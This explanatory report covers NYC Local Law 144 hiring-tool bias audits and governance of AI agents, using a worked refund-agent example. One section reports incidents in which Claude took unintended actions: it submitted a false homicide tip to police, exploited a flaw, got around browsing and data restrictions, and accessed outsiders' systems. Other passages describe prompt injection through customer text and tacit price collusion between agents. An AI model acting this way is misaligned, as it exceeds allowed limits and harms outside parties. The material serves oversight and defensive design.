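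Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation that lasted a full year could cost up to $547,500. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement, so the maximum is unclear.

### The impact ratio

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires the audit to test for disparate impact, and DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) turned this into a calculation. The auditor works out the selection rate for each group, meaning the share of its applicants whom the tool advances, and then divides:

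**impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group**

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for jobs at a supermarket chain's New York shops. The program advances 120 of the men, or 30%, and 60 of the women, or 20%. The impact ratio for women is 0.20 ÷ 0.30 = 0.67. The ratio for men is 1 because they have the highest selection rate. The auditor repeats the calculation for each ethnic group and for combinations such as Black women.

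Federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a convention called the four-fifths rule. The chain's ratio is 0.67. To reach 0.8, the program would have had to advance 72 of the women (24%), 12 more than it did. The EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and the number of applicants matters as much as the ratio. With 700 applicants, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about three times in a thousand. If three of ten men and two of ten women had advanced, the ratio would also be 0.67, but the difference would be one person.

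Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, and according to DCWP it does not require any specific action, whatever the audit finds. The chain could publish its 0.67 and keep using the program without breaking this law. But publishing the figure would give evidence to any applicant who wanted to sue under the discrimination laws, which still apply.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the program picks good cashiers. One commenter on the draft rules, in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, objected that an audit has to consider whether the scores are valid, and that a ratio alone would be misleading. A program that chose applicants by lottery would get a ratio close to 1. The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejected everyone over fifty, the kind of harm alleged in the Workday case, could get perfect results. Comparing selection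 rates is only one of several ways to measure fairness, and these can conflict.

For tools that score people, the audit counts how many in each group score above the median, the middle score of everyone assessed, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.92. If the chain has time to interview only the top 100 applicants, and those are 70 men and 30 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.43, but the published audit would still show 0.92.

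### What employers published

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, studied the law a few months after enforcement began. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search for audits and notices as a job applicant would. The students covered 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

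The students found audits from 18 employers, about 5% of the sample, and notices from 13. Only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send by email after an application. The sample also leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, and shops and warehouses may behave differently.

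Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Employers may be using fair tools, but the researchers thought it more likely that employers selectively published favourable audits. In a companion study, auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in the city had taken down a report that showed two groups below 0.8 and did not reply when the researchers asked why.

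In a later, larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 separate audits, each of a tool for a particular kind of job. This took six people hundreds of hours, because the city keeps no central register and some employers replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address.

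In this collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is closer to the earlier finding than it sounds, because each report in the Cornell study contained about 30 ratios on average, so a handful of low ones can affect many audits. The low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found all came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

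The reports had deeper problems than low ratios:

- In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. In several, the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones.
- About 16% of the reports used test data in place of real applicants. At least one auditor produced the scores with a random number generator, so its results had no connection to how the tool treats people.
- In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, which the law requires employers to publish.
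- Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools made by HireVue, a supplier of hiring software, seemed to share results from the same analyses.

The shared results may be legal, because the city lets an employer rely on data pooled from several companies if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. But employers set their own cut-offs, so a pooled audit can look fine while one contributor is rejecting most of its Black applicants.

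Missing data can change the ratio more than people expect. In the supermarket example, 60 of the 300 women advanced. If another 100 applicants had not stated their sex, and all were women who did not advance, the women's selection rate would be 60 out of 400, or 15%, and the ratio would fall to 0.5. If all 100 were women who advanced, the rate would be 160 out of 400, or 40%, which is higher than the men's rate. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the missing applicants are unlikely all to belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. The city's rules forbid inferred data, so auditors cannot fill the gap by guessing people's ethnicity from their names or addresses.

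The city also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids ratios based on three or four people, but the applicants left out are mostly Native American and Pacific Islander, and nobody publishes results for them.

### Why a missing audit proves nothing

The Cornell study found no posted audit for 95% of employers, but Wright and colleagues say explicitly that this does not show those employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit may use no such tool, or may use one in a way the law does not cover. It may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the audit somewhere the students did not find. It may also be hiding a bad result. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a situation the researchers call "null compliance". Gerchick and colleagues found that only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest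 American companies by revenue, had published audits, but this is weak evidence of noncompliance for similar reasons. Nearly all those companies use software to handle applications, but the software may only store them.

Employers make this worse because they decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Suppose two shops use the same program. One gives its score 35% of the weight, an interview 33% and experience 32%, so it needs an audit because the score counts most. The other gives the interview 40%, the score 35% and experience 25%, so it doesn't need one. The first shop could avoid the audit by changing two weights, and applicants would never know. The stated weights may also understate the score's influence, since the experiments on human review suggest that people who see a recommendation tend to follow it.

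Employers appear to use this freedom. Of the 26 employers that replied to the Cornell researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that lawyers had described clients who dropped their audits on the ground that people were sufficiently involved in the decision. Employers have a good reason to read the law this way, because publishing a ratio of 0.67 may bring a lawsuit that costs more than the fine for publishing nothing. Since the federal government turned against disparate-impact cases in 2025, that lawsuit would more likely come from applicants than from the EEOC, but the employer's incentive is much the same.

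The narrow definition has some merit because it gives employers a reason to rely less on software. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using such software for its New York jobs. But nobody can distinguish a company that has really put people in charge from one that only says it has.

Wright and colleagues would base coverage on what a tool does, so any program that scores or ranks applicants would need an audit. The EU's AI Act takes roughly this approach by listing hiring as a high-risk use. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to file audits with the city, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old ones. Either change would help, but a register of audits would still not reveal employers that wrongly file nothing. The city could also require larger employers that file no audit to submit a short signed statement that they use no covered tool, with the reason.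 Inspectors could then identify larger employers that filed neither document and prove a breach by any that filed a false statement.

Both groups of researchers also regret that the law sets no minimum result. Companies tend to game a fixed minimum such as 0.8, for example by choosing data from a favourable period. A minimum would at least stop a company from complying fully by announcing that its program favours men.

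### How the city enforced the law

DCWP mainly waited for complaints and received few. In June 2025 its commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the city council that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. She described its method as "an education-first approach" (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, published a review that called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". Auditors made test complaints about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. A low number of complaints is therefore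 weak evidence of how many employers comply. Applicants also have trouble complaining about a tool if they don't know an employer is using it.

The Comptroller's staff then repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies. DCWP had found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible breaches, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how companies had posted the results. DCWP had not used its own inspection workbook or consulted the city's technology office. No court or agency has confirmed these possible breaches, but the findings are still striking because all 32 companies came from lists that researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers that had published audits. The city had inspected companies that were trying to comply and none of the thousands that had published nothing.

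On the three questions, the city had established that the audits existed. It had hardly checked whether employers and auditors had done them properly, and nobody had asked whether applicants were better off.

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints correctly, take technical advice and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools. It refused to fully investigate the 17 possible breaches, to look for offenders beyond those in complaints, or to study why complaints were so rare. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though its methods were unlikely to find any. The Comptroller concluded that DCWP has the power to investigate on its own initiative but seldom uses it, whereas Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the city no such power. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI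 Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main figures.

The agency has since changed its approach to enforcement. Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists early cases over delivery workers' pay and employment agencies' illegal fees, including a judgment for more than $2.2 million in penalties. None of the listed cases involved Local Law 144. In the autumn, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). By November the agency had more funding, more staff and a new research and analytics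 division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) was advising companies to list their automated hiring tools before DCWP contacts them.

No fine under Local Law 144 appears to have become public so far. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees, but does not change private employers' duties. An employer deciding whether to commission an audit this winter has to consider that enforcement has been weak, but that the enforcing agency now has the means to improve it.

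### Do companies think they would pass an audit?

Two surveys from 2026 seem to conflict on whether companies believe they could pass an AI audit. Schellman, an American firm that audits and certifies companies' compliance, reported that 74% of respondents thought they could. Grant Thornton, an accounting and advisory firm, reported that 78% lacked full confidence that they could.

Much of the conflict between the two surveys comes from their wording. Someone who thinks the company would probably pass but has some doubts belongs to both Schellman's 74% and Grant Thornton's 78%. If the same 100 people had answered both surveys, both headlines would be correct if 22 were fully confident, 52 expected to pass with some doubts, and 26 expected to fail. This reading also fits Schellman's finding that only 27% called their AI governance programme fully mature, which is close to the 22% who were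 fully confident in Grant Thornton's survey.

At least 47% of Schellman's respondents expected to pass an audit with a programme that they did not consider fully mature. They may be right, since even a young programme can pass a certification audit. Whether they are right also depends on which audit they had in mind. A bias audit under Local Law 144 has no pass mark, while an inspector might ask for the records behind one application rejected last March.

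Differences between the samples may explain some of the remaining gap. People who run a compliance programme probably rate it more favourably than executives who only sign off on it, so a survey's mix of job titles can shift the result by many points. The sponsors' commercial interests may also have influenced which figure each put in its headline, though that does not make either figure false. A firm that issues certificates benefits if customers believe they are nearly ready for one, and an advisory firm benefits if customers worry that they are not.

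Neither survey tested whether the respondents were right. The Comptroller's review is a better guide, although it covers only one city and one law. The 32 companies were confident enough in their audits to publish them online, but state auditors found 17 possible breaches among them.

### Does governance reduce incidents?

There is little evidence that AI governance reduces harm, and none of it concerns the unified frameworks. Local Law 144 could have provided some, because it requires employers to publish the same figures every year. But Gerchick and colleagues could match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 with one from 2024. Some of the pairs used data from the same period, and the reports rarely made clear whether the tool had changed in between. Wright and colleagues argue that the law should be judged by whether it reduces discrimination in hiring, and conclude that nobody can tell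 whether it does. Even where employers gave up their tools, discrimination may not have fallen, because the recruiters who replaced the software may be more biased than it was.

Consultancies sometimes cite surveys in which companies with strong AI governance report fewer incidents or better returns. This correlation could arise even if governance had no effect. Well-run companies tend to have both good governance and good engineers, who would have prevented the faults anyway. The same manager usually answers the questions about governance and about results, and a manager who is proud of the programme may be slow to call a fault an incident. Companies may also have set up governance because they had a bad year, and the next year would probably have been better regardless.

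Incident counts can also make a careful company look worse than a careless one. Suppose two lenders each have 20 serious faults a year. One monitors its tools and finds 15 of them, and the other waits for complaints and finds three. In a survey, the first lender reports five times as many incidents. A board that judged its AI staff by the number of reported incidents would reward staff who wait for complaints instead of monitoring.

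Other fields have better evidence, because some inspectors choose companies at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 California workplaces that the state had picked by lottery for safety inspections with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. The inspected workplaces later had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. These results measure harm directly, and the lottery makes it unlikely that the difference arose because safer firms invite inspectors.

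A second experiment is closer to New York's situation because it concerned private auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings re-measured. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

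Under Local Law 144, the employer or the vendor chooses and pays the auditor, and nobody routinely repeats the auditor's calculations. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that marks tools as having "passed" its standards, but no published audit in which it had failed one. Hiring differs from dyeing cloth, and an impact ratio is harder to re-measure than chimney smoke, but the Gujarat result suggests that changing who picks the auditor may matter more than adding requirements to the audit.

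A company can copy some of this before a law requires it. The supermarket chain's audit committee, rather than its head of recruitment, could choose and pay the bias auditor. To test a new control, the chain could introduce it in 100 of its 200 shops, chosen at random, and have the same outsider reread 300 rejected applications from each group without knowing which group they came from. If the outsider found 30 wrong rejections among the shops without the control and 15 among those with it, the chain would have a reason to extend the control to the rest. The shops' own incident counts would be a less reliable measure, because the control could reduce faults while also causing more of them to be noticed.

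## How AI agents change company governance

Checks like these suit a system that does the same job every day. A program that ranks CVs produces a list, and somebody then acts on it. An AI agent takes actions itself, such as sending messages or changing records. Given a goal like "deal with this complaint", it chooses the steps, carries them out with other software, and may pass part of the work to another agent. (A legal agent, the question in the Workday case, is something else.)

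The most detailed official guide to governing AI agents is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). It distinguishes an agent's action-space, meaning what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, meaning how far it decides the steps for itself. An agent that can make payments can do much more damage while following a fixed procedure than an agent that can only read files can while planning freely.

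Approval before launch works well when the committee knows what the system will do. If an agent has eight tools and takes six steps, it could use them in 8⁶ = 262,144 sequences, and testers might try a few hundred. Mistakes also build up. If each of seven steps is right 98% of the time and nothing catches the errors, the agent gets the whole job right only 87% of the time. So the committee has to approve the agent's purpose and also set limits on which tools it can use, how much it can spend and when it has to stop and ask. Somebody then has to monitor what it does within those limits.

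### One refund from start to finish

Suppose a supermarket chain's online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests, and a customer writes that a €180 coffee machine arrived with a cracked tank. The shop could set the agent up like this:

| Step | Permission | Limit | When a person must approve | Log entry | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the complaint | This message and its photos | One case at a time | Staff take over any case that mentions an injury | Message, time, agent's version | Nothing to reverse |
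| Find the order | This customer's orders, without card numbers | Past two years | Name and order do not match | Every record opened | Tell the privacy officer if it opened the wrong customer's record |
| Apply the refund policy | Read the policy | Current version only | The policy does not cover the case | Version, clause and proposed result | Reopen the case |
| Pay the refund | Refund to the original card | €100 per order; €5,000 a day in total | €100 to €500; staff handle anything larger | Amount, approver, reason | Cancel within a 24-hour hold; later, ask the customer to repay |
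| Collect the machine | Send a request to the warehouse's agent | One collection per order | Collection costs more than the item | Request and reply | Cancel the collection |
| Write to the customer | Send a message from a template | One message per decision | Any promise outside the template | Full text | Send a correction, and perhaps keep the promise |

The agent would propose a refund of €180 and wait for a customer-service worker to approve it. The limit has to apply to the order, not to each payment, or the agent could pay €90 twice without approval. It might do that because a customer asked for two payments, or because the first attempt failed and two smaller ones succeeded.

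The daily limit caps losses from faults that no single case would reveal. Suppose an error in the policy file makes the agent refund every late delivery in full, at €40 each and 300 refunds an hour. That would cost €12,000 an hour, but the daily limit stops the payments after at most 125 refunds, or 25 minutes. The shop has to set the limit above an ordinary day's total and have someone available to raise it on a bad day.

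The shop can cancel a payment during the 24-hour hold, but it can't unsend an email. After the Air Canada case, it should also assume that a customer who relied on a wrong promise could hold it to that promise. The message therefore needs tighter control than its place at the end of the process suggests.

All these limits protect the shop's money, but they don't protect customers whom the agent wrongly refuses, because a refusal moves no money and needs no approval. If the agent refuses 200 requests a day and 5% of those refusals are wrong, it wrongly refuses ten customers a day without triggering an alert. To find these mistakes, the shop would have to reread a random sample of refusals, as the outside expert did for the lender.

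If the refund agent forwards the customer's own words to the warehouse's agent, it may also forward an instruction that somebody has hidden in them, such as "send a replacement to this address". IMDA recommends that agents exchange requests with fixed fields rather than free text, and that permissions do not pass from one agent to the next. The warehouse's agent would then receive an order number, an item and the word "collect", and would have no permission to pay anyone.

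Agents can also work against each other. In one of IMDA's examples, a customer-support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Both follow their instructions correctly, but the first promises the customer a refund that the second then refuses. The company needs to decide in advance which instruction takes priority.

**Whose permission the agent uses.** If the refund agent worked through an employee's account, the log would show that the employee had made hundreds of refunds overnight. IMDA advises giving each agent its own identity, linking it to a person or department accountable for it, and recording whether it acted independently or for a particular user. People should generally not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, so a worker who can approve up to €200 could not set up an agent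 that pays €500. The company should keep these identities in one list, which could be part of its AI inventory, and cancel those it no longer needs.

Dayos, a software company whose case IMDA describes, sorted its internal IT requests by how much harm an error would do, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An AI agent handles 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. IMDA reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rates, so the case shows that a company can work this way but not whether the sorting prevented harm.

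### Rules that software enforces

A shop can write "never refund more than €100 without approval" in the agent's instructions, but the agent may misread the sentence, or a customer's message may lead it to make an exception. It is safer to put the rule in separate software between the agent and the payment system. If the agent requests a €180 refund, the software checks the amount against the limit and holds the payment for approval. IMDA recommends such fixed controls especially for riskier actions.

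The Hong Kong firm Terminal 3 does something similar with its own payroll, according to IMDA. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues an authorisation specifying which employees' records the agent can use, the rules for expense claims, and the most it can transfer. If salaries come to $400,000 and the director allows a 3% margin, the agent cannot send more than $412,000. Salary figures and bank details stay in a protected part of the system that the agent cannot access. The system blocks any action outside the authorisation and records the attempt.

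Three papers from 2026 propose something broader, in which one layer of software would govern all of a company's AI.

Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, describe a "policy kernel" that receives every request an agent makes. Each request states who wants to act, what the action is, what it affects and in what circumstances. The kernel checks it against the company's policies and returns a decision together with any conditions:

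**Eval(q, Π) = (d, Γ)**

Here q is the request, Π the set of policies, d the decision and Γ the obligations that come with it. For the coffee machine refund, q would be "refund agent, pay, this order, €180, customer's first claim". The decision d could be to allow the payment, and Γ could require a worker's approval and an audit record before the payment goes through. A yes-or-no permission system cannot attach such conditions, which are what a company most often needs.

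*AGL-1*, by the independent researcher Sure (2026), covers more ground but gives less mechanical detail. Its seven domains include which documents an agent can retrieve, what it can remember, and which actions need a spending limit or an approval. Sure's main example is similar to the refund agent example. A support agent finds an outdated policy, relies on a note that another team left in its memory, and uses a tool with broader permissions than those of the employee it is helping. The model may have done what its instructions required, so a better model would not prevent the failure. For each document search, Sure wants the log to show the query, the user or agent, the access decision, the sources with their versions, and the reason.

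*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding AI applications that nobody registered. Engineering teams often send technical records of their AI applications to monitoring services. The system scans those records, adds any unknown application to the company's register, and uses temporary read-only access to check whether controls are switched on. It never collects prompts, source code or customers' personal data.

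| | UPA | AGL-1 | AI Trust OS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it would enforce | Each request, before the action | Access, memory, spending limits and approvals | Nothing at the moment of action; it finds systems and checks settings |
| Evidence | The decision and the obligations attached to it | A record of sources, policies, tools and approvals for each case | A continuous record of which controls are in place |
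| What it could miss | A wrong refund within the limits | Whatever the company's products fail to record | Agents that send no records to the monitoring services |
| State of development | Architecture, policy language and a method for evaluating them | Reference model that a company would assemble from several products | Conceptual framework, with an implementation that its designers evaluated |

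For a buyer, the important difference is between designs that enforce limits and designs that only observe. Only the first two designs would stop the €180 payment. AI Trust OS could report that the €100 limit exists, but it would be more useful for discovering that a marketing team had built a second refund agent in the spring.

AI Trust OS also uses a language model to turn successful checks into reports for the board. Directors who read only those reports would need a separate list of the checks that failed.

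UPA and AGL-1 are designs, not products that a supermarket could install. The UPA abstract contains no measured results, and its authors all work for the company SuperAgentX AI. Sure notes that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and IBM already sell parts of such a layer, including agent identities, registers and tools that apply policies. A company will probably buy those parts first and use AGL-1 to identify what is missing.

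None of the three can enforce a rule that the company has not made precise. Software can check that a refund is under €100, but not that the agent treated the customer fairly, or even that the tank was cracked. The drug company MSD has nevertheless decided that written rules are not enough for its most independent agents. According to IMDA, it is building software that enforces policy while agents run, and will not allow higher levels of autonomy until that software is in place.

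### When Claude acted on real websites

In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on other organisations' websites during tests and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, and got around restrictions on data and on its browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

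In the best-known case, from 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia through a police web form. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had the form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms.

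The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the records of the website, which had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic notified every agency involved, briefed the White House and began changing Claude's training. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

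An earlier investigation shows why detection can take so long even when a company keeps records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained access to outsiders' systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. The first search, through about 141,000 records of Claude's work, found three. The fourth, from January, was in a set of records that the search had missed and the company noticed only in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then ran a simple filter over about 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million it picked out, and found no further cases as serious.

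A company with a refund agent will have far fewer records, but it can make the same mistake and search only the logs it remembers. It should list where each agent's logs are and run a same-day software scan of every action that reaches someone outside the company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stronger measure, a classifier that recognises attempts at certain forbidden actions, blocks them before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

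Detection and reporting also need separate deadlines, because a company can be quick at one and slow at the other. The GDPR's 72 hours for reporting a personal data breach to the regulator is a sensible model for how soon to tell an outsider about an agent's mistake. To test its monitoring, the shop could plant a harmless forbidden action once a month and measure how long anyone takes to notice.

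### Official guidance and the duties that fit poorly

Singapore launched its framework for AI agents in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry, calls it the first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. Under the framework, companies should limit the risks beforehand, keep people accountable, install technical controls, and prepare the staff and customers who use agents. Companies supplied the framework's case studies about themselves, so it describes few failures.

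Other official guidance on agents is less detailed or narrower. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has published a note on agents and data protection, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*. NIST's general framework applies to agents only in broad terms, and its newer work on AI security controls is mostly about attacks. American bank supervisors left agents out of their April 2026 guidance on models.

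Many duties on deployers transfer to agents without much trouble. A company can tell customers that they are dealing with AI, give somebody the power to switch the agent off, and write disclosure into its contracts. The most serious mismatch comes from duties that assume a system has a fixed purpose. Suppose a store manager asks a general office agent to fill the gaps in Saturday's rota, and the agent gives the best shifts to the fastest cashiers. The EU's AI Act lists allocating work based on individual behaviour as a high-risk use, so the store may have started a high-risk use in an afternoon, without buying anything, filing a request or updating its AI inventory. It is unclear whether the company has changed the agent's intended purpose, just as it is when an employee sorts CVs with a chatbot.

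Logging duties also fit agents poorly. Article 26 covers logs under the deployer's control, but records of the refund are split among the shop's database, the model supplier, a payment firm and a courier. Unless the shop keeps its own record of the whole case, it may comply with the law and still be unable to reconstruct what happened.

Human oversight can't require a person to approve each step an agent takes. IMDA concedes that people can't continuously supervise every agent once a company uses many of them. It suggests requiring approval only for serious, irreversible or unusual actions, then tracking how often reviewers reject requests and how quickly they respond. It also says agents should stop by default when no reviewer is available.

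An agent can write a fluent explanation of its reasons, but IMDA warns that the explanation may not reflect what produced the action. If a law entitles somebody to an explanation, the company should base it on the log, which shows the records the agent opened and the rule it applied.

### Whether agents need new rules

Companies have always delegated work to people who might make mistakes, and the law holds them responsible for those mistakes, as it held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot. Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. Most of the refund agent's controls are versions of old methods for supervising staff, such as spending limits, second signatures and surprise audits.

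Special rules for AI agents would also need to define them, and IMDA says there is no consensus on what an AI agent is. Detailed AI laws can be rewritten quickly, as Colorado's was. A statute that prescribed today's controls could require companies to keep using them after better ones exist.

The comparison with staff has limits. A clerk who receives 300 identical refund requests in an hour will probably ask a colleague about them, and fears losing the job, but an agent may process them all. Supervision that catches a careless employee within a week could be far too slow for an agent. This is a stronger argument for faster supervision than for a new law, because a court can consider speed when it decides what reasonable care requires.

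Outsiders have a stronger claim to new rules than customers, who have a contract with the shop. The Philadelphia police had no connection to the test that produced the tip, and they lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents would not help them much either, because it covers only high-risk systems. A company whose agent misuses a stranger's website can often keep quiet, and the stranger may never find out.

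Some problems also arise between companies that each behave reasonably. IMDA gives the example of pricing agents at rival firms that monitor each other's prices and settle on higher ones without anyone agreeing to it. Competition law mostly depends on finding an agreement, so a firm supervising its own agent would find nothing wrong. Websites also can't reliably tell whose agent is visiting them unless companies adopt a common way to identify agents, which no single company can create.

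Existing law therefore seems enough for what a company owes its own customers and staff, provided that courts expect supervision to keep pace with the agent. There is a stronger case for two narrow laws, one requiring agents to identify the company behind them when they act on somebody else's system, and one setting a deadline for that company to report harmful or false actions to whoever received them. Neither would dictate how a company builds its agents. In the meantime, a company can have its agents put its name and a contact address in every form they submit.
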